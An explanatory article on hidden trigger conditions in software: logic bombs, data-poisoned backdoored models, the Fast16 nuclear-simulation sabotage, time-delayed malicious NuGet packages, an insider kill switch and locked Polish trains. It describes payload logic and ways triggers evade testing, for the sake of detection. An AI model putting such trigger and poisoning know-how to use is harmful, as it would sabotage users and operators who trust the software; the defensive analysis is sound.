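# Hidden trigger conditions in trusted software and backdoored machine-learning models

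## What a hidden trigger is and why testing misses it

A hidden trigger is a condition in software that determines when the software becomes harmful. Until the condition is met, the program does what its users installed it to do. Afterwards it may delete files, crash, or give plausible but wrong answers. Employees have planted such code for money or revenge, and states appear to have used it for sabotage. A machine-learning model can contain the same kind of condition in a form that is much harder to read.

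The *trigger condition* is what must be true before the hidden behaviour starts, and the *payload* is the harmful behaviour itself. Both are in a *carrier application*, a useful program that people trust. *Dormancy* is the period when the hidden behaviour is present but has not started. A *logic bomb* is code hidden in a program to do harm when a set condition is met, and a *time bomb* is a logic bomb whose condition is a date or time.

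An unnoticed logic bomb isn't always dormant, because it can go off and be mistaken for an ordinary fault. David Tinley, a contract programmer, wrote software for Siemens that malfunctioned after a certain time, so that the company would pay him to repair it. Nobody recognised the logic bombs for two years. They came to light when Tinley was out of town and had to hand over the administrative password.

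MITRE's *CWE-511*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, gives the official definition: code "designed to disrupt the legitimate operation of the product" when a certain time has passed or a logical condition is met. It lists dates and times, random number generators and counters as typical triggers. The wording goes back to *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994), which also gives an example of a hidden condition. A cash machine should permit transactions if the PIN the customer keys in matches the PIN on the card, but a dishonest programmer adds a few characters so that it also permits them if the PIN keyed in is 9999. Strictly, this is a trapdoor, since it gives the programmer access and does no damage by itself, but it uses the same kind of hidden condition. Landwehr and colleagues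 note that a code reviewer would easily spot the addition but a customer never would.

For detection, MITRE advises running live tests, recording which parts of the code ran, and closely inspecting the rest. This helps because a dormant payload is code that has not run. But it can miss the cash-machine condition, which sits in a line that every transaction executes, so a tool that counts lines will report it as tested. Only a tool that records each half of the "or" separately would show that the second half never came true.

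Code that stops a program on a set date is a logic bomb only if the behaviour is unwanted and undisclosed. Ordinary trial programs also stop after a set period, and test versions of commercial software often expire when the final version comes out. In 1979 Brian Reid, who had written the word-processing system Scribe, agreed to add functions that shut down freely copied versions after 90 days unless the user paid for an unlocking code. OWASP's *Logic/time bomb* uses malice to distinguish a logic bomb from an "easter egg", a harmless surprise that programmers leave in their work. A reviewer can check whether the licence or manual mentions the date and whether the program gives the real reason when it stops. If the manual doesn't mention the date and the program imitates a random crash, the code is a time bomb.

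### A condition that no line states

A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them line by line. A network for recognising faces begins as a long list of numbers, called weights, with random values. A developer feeds in a photograph, which the computer also stores as a list of numbers, and the computer combines the two lists by multiplication and addition to produce a name. The training program compares that name with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model gives the right names for photographs that were not among its examples.

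An attacker who can add or alter training examples can exploit the same process, which is called *data poisoning*. If some of the examples pair a particular mark with the answer the attacker wants, training fits that association into the weights along with everything else. The result is a *backdoored model*, which works normally except on inputs that carry the mark, called its trigger. In a face-recognition login, for instance, the trigger can be a pair of glasses. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, and *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger on which it gives the attacker's chosen output.

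A reviewer who finds a hidden "if" in a program can read exactly what it tests and delete it. In a backdoored model, the condition is spread over many weights, which may also help with ordinary recognition, so a reviewer has no single line to find and nothing obvious to remove. Coverage analysis, which identifies code that the tests never ran, is of little help because an ordinary network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, with or without the trigger. The condition is also less exact than an "if". A program's test for 9999 succeeds every time on 9999 and never on 9998, while a model may miss its trigger in bad light or respond to something that merely resembles it.

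### What a trigger can observe

In either form, a trigger can depend only on information that reaches the software. Sorting triggers by that information is practical because testers then know what to vary.

In its guidance on IBM's z/OS mainframe system, Broadcom calls the date the most common trigger and suggests looking for it in routines for billing cycles and month-end closings, which already handle dates and are certain to run regularly. A date trigger can also keep a payload inactive for a long time. One set of code packages for Microsoft's .NET platform contained payloads set for 2027 and 2028.

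A trigger can be a count, such as the number of times a function has run or the number of people who have installed a program. It can also depend on where the software is running, based on a satellite position or network address, or on who is using it and on which machine. OWASP gives the example of a program that watches a company's payroll and attacks when a particular employee loses their job. The trigger can also be in the data that the software is processing, such as a phrase in a document or a value in a calculation. Broadcom calls code triggered by input data an "event bomb" and notes that one program can contain both an event bomb and a time bomb.

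A tester can change the clock, repeat an action or fake a location. Triggers based on identity are harder to test because the tester has to guess whom the attacker had in mind. Triggers based on data are usually the hardest, because a useful program can receive a nearly endless range of inputs. MITRE's list also includes random number generators, which give the tester no condition to vary, so the tester can only run the program again.

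### Fast16, a trigger in the physics

The sabotage program fast16 shows how narrow a condition on data can be. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026) was the first public analysis, but the build dates in the program's files run from June to August 2005, about two years before attackers used Stuxnet, the better-known program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

Fast16 installs a driver that loads when Windows starts and sits between the disk and the rest of the system. Whenever the machine reads a program file, the driver checks for signs that the developers built it with Intel's compiler, then compares its code with 101 patterns. Where the code matches, the driver changes it in memory. The carrier application is the victim's own simulation software. (SentinelLABS instead uses "carrier" for the service program that brings the driver onto the machine.) MITRE's advice to verify a product's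 integrity at installation would not have helped, because the victim installed a genuine product.

To identify the targeted product, SentinelLABS turned the patterns into search signatures, ran them over a large collection of software from the period, and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. The strongest candidates were three engineering packages, including LS-DYNA, which car makers use to model crashes. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, were targets and described the trigger conditions.

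In LS-DYNA, the payload alters results only when three conditions are met. The user must have chosen one of three equations of state that model high explosives (an equation of state gives a material's pressure as its density changes). A certain quantity in the simulation must then rise to five times its starting value. Finally, the material's density must reach 30 g/cm³. Uranium at rest has a density of about 19 g/cm³, and according to Symantec it reaches 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion-type nuclear weapon. The payload then lowers the stress values that the program reports, by a proportion that grows with density and would leave them at 1% of the true values at 60 g/cm³. If the decrease is linear, a simulation that reaches 33 g/cm³ reports about 90% of the true value. Another tampering routine checks a count as well as the data, and leaves the results unchanged on the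 first and sixteenth passes.

Ordinary customers would not have come close to meeting this condition. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* points out that the target material is far denser than the metals that commercial users of the two programs commonly study. A car maker could have run crash simulations on an infected machine for years and had correct results every time.

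The obvious way for the intended victims to check a result was to repeat the calculation on another computer. But Fast16 spread by itself through the local network, so the second computer was likely to give the same wrong answer. It also did not install on machines where it found any of 18 security products, so an investigator using such a machine would have had no hidden behaviour to observe.

Even with the code available, analysts could read the condition without understanding it. In April, before Symantec's findings, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) traced the logic step by step, found the multiplication by five and the sloping reduction, and listed constants such as 19, 48 and 60, but could not identify what they measured and guessed that it was the strength of some material. The constants make sense as densities in g/cm³: 19 is the density of uncompressed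 uranium, and 48 and 60 are among the end points that Symantec later reported. Working out what would satisfy a trigger condition is a separate task from finding it, and in this case it required knowledge of weapons physics.

It is uncertain whether the victims noticed anything. The physicist David Albright, quoted in Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, thinks the target was Iran and that engineers would have found nothing odd in values 1 to 5 percent too low. If the error grows linearly with density, it passes 5 percent in LS-DYNA at about 31.5 g/cm³, so a run that reached much higher densities would have looked stranger. Symantec sees a hint that somebody became suspicious. The patterns fall into nine or ten groups, one for each version of the simulation software, and a group for an older version seems to have been added after one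 for a newer version, as if the users had gone back to the old release when their results stopped making sense. This inference assumes that the groups appear in the order they were written, which nobody outside the operation can confirm.

The security industry noticed very little. The name surfaced in 2017 in a leak of US National Security Agency tools, and that October someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus engines. Zetter Zero Day reports that a SentinelOne researcher found the sample in 2019 but could not decipher it for years, until he and a colleague used AI tools to help. When they published their findings, only one engine on the site flagged the file, with low confidence.

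### How many tests it takes

Testing a program by running it is a form of *dynamic analysis*, as opposed to *static analysis*, which examines the program without running it. How well it works against a hidden trigger depends mostly on one number. Let p be the probability that a single test meets the trigger condition, and suppose that the tests are independent of one another. One test misses with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that figure must fall to 0.05, which gives

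n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. A trigger that one test in a hundred meets takes about 300 tests. A trigger that one test in a million meets takes about three million, or 35 days of continuous running at one test a second.

By the same formula, a tester who runs 10,000 tests without incident can claim with 95% confidence only that p is below 3 in 10,000. If people use the software a million times a day in the same way as the tests did, the trigger could still activate up to 300 times daily.

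An attacker who plants a logic bomb, unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, chooses p and can make it as small as they like. If the trigger is a string of eight random lower-case letters, a tester who types random strings of that length has one chance in about 209 billion per attempt, and 3/p attempts would take about 20,000 years at one per second. This is why Landwehr and colleagues expected more testing and code review to help against inadvertent flaws but much less against malicious ones.

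The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the situation the attacker had in mind, and that the tester will recognise the payload. Neither assumption holds for Fast16. A thousand crash simulations would never reach a density of 30 g/cm³, and a tester who did reach it would see a plausible pressure curve and could detect the error only by comparing it with a correct one.

A future date is the extreme case. Under today's clock p is exactly zero, so the chance of missing the trigger, (1 − p)ⁿ, is one however many tests are run. The tester has to change the clock. If the condition is "on or after this date", one run with the clock set ten years ahead will meet it, provided that the run reaches the right function and the program takes its time from the machine and not from a remote server. If the condition is "on this date only", the tester needs a run for each day, or about 3,650 for the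 decade, which can still be done in an afternoon for a small program. If the attacker combines the single date with an input that turns up once in a million tests, each day needs three million runs, and the total is about eleven billion.

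## Code packages set to fail in 2027 and 2028

The .NET packages with payloads set for 2027 and 2028 combine a date trigger with a random number. In 2023 and 2024, someone using the name shanhai666 published twelve packages on NuGet, the main public source of reusable code for .NET, and nine of them contained a payload. Pandya (2025) counted 9,488 downloads of the nine in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, a report for the security company Socket. Eight handle databases and, after a set date, crash the program that uses them. The ninth, Sharp7Extend, handles industrial controllers and starts doing harm as soon as a program uses it.

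### How the harmful lines reached a program

For common jobs, such as connecting to a database, programmers usually add a package that somebody else has written. Microsoft's *An introduction to NuGet* describes a NuGet package as a ZIP file that holds compiled code and a short description with a version number. Once a programmer chooses a package, NuGet downloads it, and the programmer's code can use its functions. If that package needs other packages, NuGet downloads those too, so a program can contain code that nobody on the team chose or looked at.

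The carrier application in this case is whatever program a developer builds with one of the packages. The attacker doesn't need to know what it is or who runs it. The packages worked as advertised, storing and looking up records, dividing long results into pages, inserting data in bulk and keeping logs. Pandya found about 20 harmful lines among thousands of useful ones. The three packages without a payload made shanhai666's record look more respectable to anyone who checked. All the packages came from one account but listed different author names.

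The harmful lines use extension methods, an ordinary feature of the C# programming language that lets a package add a function to a type of object somebody else wrote. .NET programs put each database query into a "command" object, and the packages add a function named Exec to that object. To a programmer, calling Exec looks the same as calling a built-in function. Exec checks the computer's clock against the trigger date. If the date has not passed, it returns the command unchanged, and the query runs as usual.

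Pandya writes that these functions run automatically with every query, but they run only with queries that go through Exec. Microsoft's *Extension members* explains that an extension method cannot replace a built-in function with the same name and inputs, because the program always uses the built-in one. Either the developer's code or the package's own query functions must therefore call Exec. A program that includes the package but sends its queries only through .NET's standard functions never reaches the date check, and a test that uses only those functions would miss it.

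### The dates

One package for Microsoft's SQL Server database, which The Hacker News (2025) identifies as MCDbRepository, has a trigger date of 8 August 2027. A second version for SQL Server and the code for two other databases, PostgreSQL and SQLite, have a trigger date of 29 November 2028.

The 2027 date appears in the code as separate numbers for year, month and day. The 2028 date appears as 1859127528479, a count of milliseconds since the start of 1970, so searching the code for "2028" will not find it. Pandya converts the count to 11:18:48 UTC, but the correct time is 16:18:48 UTC, which is 11:18:48 in New York. The difference matters only to someone testing within a few hours of the trigger.

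Pandya says the longest wait between installation and activation is three years. But shanhai666 last updated SqlUnicornCore, one of the packages set to activate in 2028, on 26 October 2024. A developer who installed it that day would have had a working program for just over four years before the code activated.

### One chance in five at every query

Once the date has passed, each call to Exec draws a random whole number and kills the program if the number is above 80. Pandya gives the chance as 20%. Each draw is separate from the last, so the formula for n tests that all miss a trigger, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives a program's chance of surviving n queries:

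0.8ⁿ

The program has about an 11% chance of surviving 10 queries and about a 1% chance of surviving 20. E is the expected number of queries up to and including the one that crashes the program. The program always makes one query, and with probability 0.8 it survives and the expected number of further queries is again E, so E = 1 + 0.8E, which gives E = 5.

Pandya estimates the time to failure by dividing this average by the rate of queries. An online shop that makes 100 queries a minute would fail after about 3 seconds, a hospital system that makes 50 after about 6 seconds, and a financial system that makes 500 in less than a second.

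The true chance of a kill is 19.2% per query, slightly lower than 20%. The code sets the range as 1 to 100, but the upper limit is excluded, according to Tutorialspoint's *Random.Next() Method in C#*, so the draw runs from 1 to 99. Of those 99 numbers, 19 are above 80. The program has a 12% chance of surviving 10 queries and a 1.4% chance of surviving 20.

### Why it would look like a fault

A developer looking for the cause of a crash usually starts by repeating what the program was doing when it crashed. Here the same query will work four times out of five, which suggests that the fault is in the network or the hardware rather than the query. The payload also leaves little evidence, because it stops the program at once with a standard .NET function, Process.Kill, and writes no error to a log. Microsoft's *Process.Kill Method* warns that data the program was editing can be lost, so damaged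 records may make the cause even harder to find.

How well this works depends on how busy the program is. An office tool that makes one query an hour would crash about every five hours, at irregular times, and people might put up with it for months. But if a shop's software ran properly for three years and then, from midnight on a particular day, failed every three seconds, its engineers would soon ask what happened at midnight, particularly if other companies had the same trouble on the same day. Once somebody suspects the date, the random number gives little protection, because 14 queries on a test machine with its clock set past the date give a 96% chance of at least one crash.

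Finding out how the payload got in is harder. Pandya points out that developers who installed a package in 2024 will often have changed projects or employers by 2027 or 2028, so nobody may remember why it is there. Engineers often deal with a sudden failure by undoing recent changes, but the harmful change would be years old, so even last month's backup would contain the payload.

A company that keeps good records has a better chance of investigating than Pandya's "nearly impossible" suggests. NuGet keeps a list of the packages in each project, with their versions, and developers normally store it with their source code. If the company has kept the history of that code, a search can show when a malicious package was added and who added it. The names to search for are MyDbRepository, MCDbRepository, SqlDbRepository, SqlRepository, SqlUnicornCoreTest, SqlUnicornCore, SqlUnicorn.Core, SqlLiteRepository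 and Sharp7Extend.

A search of the project file alone would miss a harmful package that came in with another one. In NuGet's current format, that file names only the packages the developer chose directly, and a separate, automatically generated file lists the packages that those packages depend on. Pandya's warning applies best to a company that bought a finished program from a supplier and never had the project files.

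### Sharp7Extend

Sharp7Extend is for programs that communicate with a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as motors and valves. Its name makes it look like an enhanced version of Sharp7, a genuine, free library for communicating with Siemens S7 controllers from .NET. Sharp7Extend contains a complete, unmodified copy of Sharp7, so communication with a controller works when a developer tests it.

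The package has two payloads. One is the random kill from the database packages with the date comparison reversed, so it runs before 6 June 2028 and stops on that day. While it is active, each call to BeginTran, a function the package adds to Sharp7's connection object, has a 20% chance of killing the program. At ten calls a minute, a program would last about 30 seconds on average.

Pandya treats the reversal as deliberate, a way to disrupt factories immediately while more victims install the database packages. It could also be a mistake, and the code alone isn't enough to tell which. The date, 6 June 2028, falls between the trigger dates of the database packages, and a single reversed comparison sign would turn a payload meant to start on that day into one that ends on it. A mistake would also explain why someone who hid eight payloads for years let the ninth crash programs during their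 first tests.

The other payload interferes with writes, which send new values or commands from a program to the controller. When the program starts, the package looks in the program's settings for an encrypted trigger date. The package as shanhai666 published it contains no such setting, so the code uses a random delay of 30 to 90 minutes instead. After that, according to Pandya, 80% of writes silently fail. A machine may not receive a command, or a safety system may not engage.

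A Sharp7 function returns 0 when it finishes without errors and another number if something goes wrong, according to Snap7's *Project overview*, the manual for the genuine library. Sharp7Extend returns 0 for the failed writes, so the program records them as successful and the failures are silent. The function that Pandya prints only replaces the result with 0, which by itself would conceal a failed write but not cause one. His finding that the data never reaches the controller must therefore rest on other parts of the package.

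The 6 June 2028 end date applies only to the kills. In the code that Pandya prints, the write failures have no end date.

In many programs, the kills would end the process before the write failures could begin, although Pandya describes the two payloads as working together once the delay is over. A program that calls BeginTran ten times a minute would have to survive 300 calls to reach the 30-minute mark, and the chance of that is 0.8³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁹. Each restart also begins a new delay. Until June 2028, the write failures therefore mainly threaten programs that call BeginTran rarely. A program that calls it only once, on connecting, has an 80% chance of surviving. After that date, the crashes would stop, but every long-running program that uses the package's write functions would be exposed to the write failures. Operators might well conclude that the fault had cleared up while the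 controller continued to miss most of its commands.

A reviewer can test for this payload by writing a value to the controller and reading it back by a separate route. Pandya recommends such checks for industrial sites. With an 80% failure rate, two writes have a 96% chance of exposing the problem if the program has been running for more than 90 minutes.

### Discovery, removal and later cases

Socket found the packages by static analysis, 21 months before the earliest trigger date. Its AI-based scanner flagged Sharp7Extend for malicious code and for a name that imitates a trusted library. The oldest of the nine packages had been available for about two and a half years by then. Sharp7Extend, last updated in August 2024, had been terminating programs for over a year wherever developers used it as intended. Neither Pandya nor The Hacker News names anyone who had noticed.

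Socket reported the nine packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025 and published its findings the next day, while developers could still download them. NuGet no longer hosts any of the twelve packages, including the three harmless ones. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting sharp7extend package, versions [0,]* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, has listed every version of Sharp7Extend as malicious since 7 November 2025.

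Removing a package from NuGet prevents new downloads but doesn't affect programs that developers have already built with it. NuGet also keeps local copies on developers' machines, so a company can go on building a harmful package into new versions of its software. The 9,488 downloads are a poor guide to how many companies are affected, because one company may download a package many times and some downloads never end up in a finished program.

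Nobody has publicly identified shanhai666. Pandya suspects a Chinese author because of the name and some Chinese error messages in the code, but this is weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name or copy code. No later findings about these packages appear to be public. *13 Malicious NuGet Packages Target .NET Developers With Fake Job Assessments* (Pandya, 2026) covers a different campaign, which steals passwords and other credentials.

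A more recent NuGet case used a much narrower condition. The Hacker News' *Trojanized Newtonsoft.Json Fork Hides Game-Rigging Code in a Working Library* (2026) reports on Newtonsoftt.Json.Net, a working copy of the very popular Newtonsoft.Json library with an extra "t" in its name. Its payload rigs the results of a betting game run by Digitain. The payload starts only after the program has set a particular option and a random delay has passed, and it can succeed only where it finds a function belonging to that game. Most, if not all, of the package's roughly 1,200 downloads went to other developers, who got a library that worked. Changing the clock would not expose the payload, because a tester would need Digitain's own software to see it work.

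### A condition set by an insider

An employee can choose a trigger condition that depends on the employer's actions. Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. The US Justice Department does not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing the news site Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a maker of power-management equipment. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems.

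According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu had introduced his malicious code by 4 August 2019. Part of it took effect without a long delay, creating new tasks without ending them until the servers crashed or froze. He also deleted his colleagues' profile files. The logic bomb was separate code that checked whether Lu's own account was still active in Active Directory, the company's system for user accounts. If the company disabled his account, the code would lock out everyone else. Lu named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

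The condition was met on 9 September 2019, and the code locked out thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Two U.S. Department of Justice press releases differ slightly on what happened that day. According to one, the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. According to the other, *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, it dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Leave fits the dates better, since both releases say his employment ended in October 2019. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and on 21 August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

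Ordinary testing would not have triggered Lu's code, because testers have no reason to disable a colleague's account. Before a developer with wide access leaves, a company can disable that person's account on a test copy of its systems and see what else stops working. It can also search its code for checks on one named person's account, which have few legitimate uses. The check on Davis Lu's account also made him a more obvious suspect than a 2027 trigger date would have, because the account concerned mainly him and any author could have chosen the date.

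Outside attackers have since used the same kind of condition. In May 2026, iTnews' *Mini Shai-Hulud worm injects disk wiper into Microsoft Azure PyPI package* described an attack on packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. The malware steals access tokens, which let programs log in to other services, and checks every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still works. If the owner has cancelled it, the malware deletes the files in the user's home directory. Victims normally respond to a theft by cancelling the token, just as companies disable the accounts of departing employees, but here they have to remove the malware's check first.

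## Polish trains that stopped running after independent repair

In 2016, Newag, a train manufacturer in southern Poland, sold eleven Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. In 2022, several of them would not move after an independent workshop had serviced them. Three security researchers say the trains' software contained hidden conditions designed to stop them. Newag is suspected of programming these conditions but denies it. Polish courts have yet to settle the dispute.

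The trains needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres. Their warranty had expired, so the railway invited bids, and a workshop called Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS) won with an offer of about $5.5 million for all eleven. Newag bid about $750,000 more, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), a detailed account of the researchers' first talk.

SPS took the first train apart, sent the parts to their makers for checks, and put it back together following Newag's 20,000-page manual. According to *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*, by Redford, q3k and MrTick, the screens then showed that the train was ready, and the brakes released when the driver pushed the lever forward, but the train did not move. ("DRM", or digital rights management, is software that restricts what buyers can do with a product.) The inverters, which supply power to the motors, were delivering no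 voltage. A second train behaved the same way after its overhaul. When SPS coupled a working train to one of the dead ones to tow it, the working train stopped too, and the three researchers still did not know why when they gave their first talk. A workshop in Szczecin had the same trouble with another operator's Impuls.

Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual mentions no such system. The railway had to cut its timetable, and SPS faced penalties of over $1,000 for a day's delay. Someone at SPS typed "Polish hackers" into Google and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions. SPS hired Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, who use the names Redford, q3k and MrTick.

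### How the researchers got a train to move

The researchers first needed a copy of the software in the train's control computer. The computer maker's tools could load new software but not copy what was already installed. While experimenting with an older version, the researchers disabled one of their two spare computers. They eventually found a debugging connection, which engineers use to inspect a computer from outside, and copied the memory byte by byte. They then improved support for the computer's processor in Ghidra, a free program that turns machine code into readable code, and used it to analyze the copy.

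Reading the code was slow. After six weeks, SPS told the researchers that the railway would cancel the contract in about a week and take the trains to Newag.

By then they had copied the memory of several control computers, some from trains that ran and some from trains that did not. They compared the copies and looked for values that were set in one train and zero in another. Such a value, called a flag, can record that a lock is on. They tested their guesses at a desk by changing flags and checking whether the computer was ready to switch on the inverters. This worked because a control computer removed from its train runs briefly before it detects that the rest of the train is missing.

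Less than a day before the deadline, they found a combination that seemed to work. It failed on the train itself because they had forgotten one flag. After they corrected it, the train started at 8:42 a.m., 48 minutes before a delegation from the railway was due, and SPS kept its contract.

In August 2022, the same equipment worked once the flags had changed, which showed that the train's motors and wiring were sound. The researchers took months more to find the conditions in the code that had set the flags. They made their findings public at a conference in Warsaw on 5 December 2023 and gave a more technical talk in Hamburg on 27 December.

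### The conditions they reported

The most common condition was that the train had stood still for a set number of days, according to *Hacking a train* (Titterington, 2024), a summary of the Hamburg talk for the security company Kaspersky. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Explain Exactly How They Fixed Trains That the Manufacturer Bricked* gives the number as 21. A train in regular service rarely stands still for three weeks, but one in for a major overhaul easily can. The condition does not depend on the train's location, so it would also stop a train that had waited three weeks in a siding for a spare part.

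One version of the software avoided this problem by checking the train's GPS position. Bazański, posting as q3k, says the coordinates confined the locking to independent workshops. In the logic that BadCyber published, a train locked if it spent at least ten days inside any of seven rectangles on the map. The first coordinates that the researchers recognised, 53.13845 and 17.99011, are next to the main railway station in Bydgoszcz, at a site belonging to PESA, a rival train maker. The rectangle there measures only about 40 by 550 metres, so its author must have had a particular site in mind. PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains now* reports that another rectangle covered a workshop belonging to SPS.

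One of the seven rectangles covered Newag's own workshop, but a train there locked only if a separate flag was also set, presumably so that someone could test the lock. The coordinates are the hardest of the reported conditions to explain innocently. A safety system might have a reason to stop a train that has stood for too long, but being in a competitor's workshop doesn't make a train more dangerous.

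Another condition locked the train if a component's serial number had changed. Such a check could have an honest purpose, since an unsuitable part may be unsafe, but the manual should then tell a workshop how to register the new part. Pressing certain buttons in the cab in the right order released the lock, and Bazański says that none of this was documented. After the press reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed the button sequence but left the locks in place.

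One train had code that made it "break down" after a million kilometres, when its overhaul was due. Here too, a manufacturer might have an honest reason for the limit, such as keeping an overdue train out of service. In that case, the screen should show that the overhaul is overdue, and the manual should describe the limit.

The date condition contained a mistake. On 21 November 2022, a train that was not in a workshop reported a failed compressor and would not raise its pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead wire. Mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. In the software, the researchers found code that reported a compressor failure if three comparisons were all true:

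- the day is 21 or later
- the month is 11 or later
- the year is 2021 or later

The train had been due for servicing on 21 November 2021, so the programmer probably meant "on or after 21 November 2021". But the code tests the day, month and year separately, so 5 January 2022 fails because its day and month are too low. The full condition is true only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, a total of 21 days a year. The train went in for maintenance early and returned to service in January 2022, so it missed both periods in 2021 and ran normally until the following November.

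Reports of this failure differ on its date and the number of trains involved. 404 Media dates it to 21 December, which also meets the condition, but a train in daily use would already have stopped in November. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate*, citing the Polish news site Onet, says several trains failed after 21 November 2022, while PC Gamer quotes Bazański as saying that one train had the date check.

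Because of this mistake, a single test with the clock set years ahead would miss the condition on 344 days of the year. To catch badly written date conditions as well, a tester has to try every day of a future year.

One train also contained a device labelled as a converter between two kinds of network and connected to a mobile-phone modem. The control computer sent it the train's lock status. Nothing stopped working when the researchers removed the device. Bazański says that in some cases the equipment appeared able to lock a train remotely. If so, the trigger could be a message from outside the train, and changing the clock, position or parts would not reveal it.

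### Why it helped to have many trains

BadCyber reports that the researchers examined 29 trains from several operators and found functions missing from the official instructions in 24 of them. Titterington also counts 24 affected trains, but out of 30. By either count, about four in five of the trains had hidden logic of some kind. Many of the examined trains came to the researchers because they had broken down, so the share across all Impuls trains in Poland is probably lower.

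With only a train that would not run, the researchers would have had a long list of stored values and little idea which were unusual. A working train of the same model provides a comparison. If the equipment is sound and the software is the same, values that match on the two trains' computers cannot explain why only one train moves, so the investigator can concentrate on the values that differ.

Suppose that two train computers run the same software and differ in 40 flags. An investigator can copy all 40 flags from the working train and check that the computer is ready to run, then restore the old flags one at a time, resetting each before trying the next. This takes 41 tests, while trying every combination would take 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The method works if any one of the flags is enough to stop the train. The Impuls seems to have behaved this way, since a single forgotten flag kept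 it from starting. If the lock needs two flags at once, restoring them singly will miss it, and testing every pair takes another 780 tests.

The Impuls trains were difficult to compare because almost every one had its own software version and set of functions, so many of the differences had nothing to do with the locks. But the variety also provided evidence. The workshop coordinates were in one version, and the date check was in one train. An investigator who had examined only a train with the standstill condition might have taken it for a badly documented safety feature. That explanation became much less plausible alongside a list of competitors' workshops and a false compressor fault.

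Comparing copies of software doesn't reveal a hidden condition when every copy contains it and none has yet met it. Everyone who downloaded a particular version of shanhai666's database packages received the same file, so comparing two customers' copies before the trigger date would have shown no difference. The locked trains were easier to investigate because some had already met their conditions while others had not.

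### When the manufacturer is the suspect

A customer who suspects tampering can compare the installed software with an official copy from the manufacturer. If the two match, nobody has changed the software since it left the factory. But a match can't rule out a hidden condition written by the manufacturer, because the condition would be in both copies. The manufacturer can also omit the condition from the manual and remove evidence with an ordinary update. The researchers' copies of the trains' memory are valuable partly because Newag could not alter them later.

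Newag denies programming its trains to fail in other companies' workshops and says nobody has proved that it wrote the code in question. It says SPS could not service the trains properly and blamed the manufacturer to avoid contractual penalties. According to Railway Supply, Newag said as early as July 2022 that someone had interfered with the trains' safety system. After the researchers' first talk, Newag demanded that operators take the "hacked" trains out of service because they might be unsafe. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* says Newag could not substantiate that claim.

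Someone other than Newag could in principle have altered the software, since workshops have physical access to the control computers and the computer maker's tools let users load new software. But an outside culprit would have needed access to trains from several operators and a reason to lock them in workshops that compete with Newag. If SPS were responsible, it would have had to target one of its own workshops and then pay penalties for the delay. The researchers are also unlikely culprits, because SPS hired them after the trains had stopped. In its lawsuit, Newag reportedly accepts that the researchers did not modify the software in the controllers.

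Two more pieces of evidence suggest that Newag at least knew about the locks. Bazański says that after one of Newag's updates, the cab display warned of copyright violations when some of the conditions for a lock were true but the train was still running. Whoever wrote those warnings must have known the conditions. *We've not been trained for this*, a summary of a December 2024 talk by Redford, q3k and MrTick, reports that operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train. It says Newag did this in ten minutes, while maintaining that it knew nothing about any locks. A manufacturer might be able to clear a lock it had not written, but it could hardly do so without knowing the lock was there.

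Most of this evidence comes from the researchers, whom SPS paid and Newag is suing. An independent expert could test it by compiling Newag's archived source code for one software version and comparing the result with the memory of a train that ran that version. If the compiled program contained the locks, Newag's claim that somebody else added them would be very hard to defend. If it did not, the expert would still have to show that nobody had edited the archive. No such comparison appears to be public.

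### The lawsuits and investigations

Newag has sued both SPS and the researchers. In Warsaw, where the first hearing took place on 28 August 2024, it is claiming more than 6.4 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition. In Gdańsk, it is claiming more than 5.1 million złoty, partly for damage to its reputation. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (March 2026) describes both cases as undecided.

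The copyright claim is about whether the researchers had the right to read the software. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), the company's account of the affair, argues that only an authorised holder of a program may decompile it (turn its machine code back into readable form). Newag says that neither the researchers nor SPS nor the railway qualified, because the railway had never bought a licence for the control software. If the courts accept this, a company could have no lawful way to find out why software had stopped a train it owned. Spider's Web, however, cites rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that allow people to analyse a program to correct errors. A court could decide the copyright claim without ruling on who wrote the locks.

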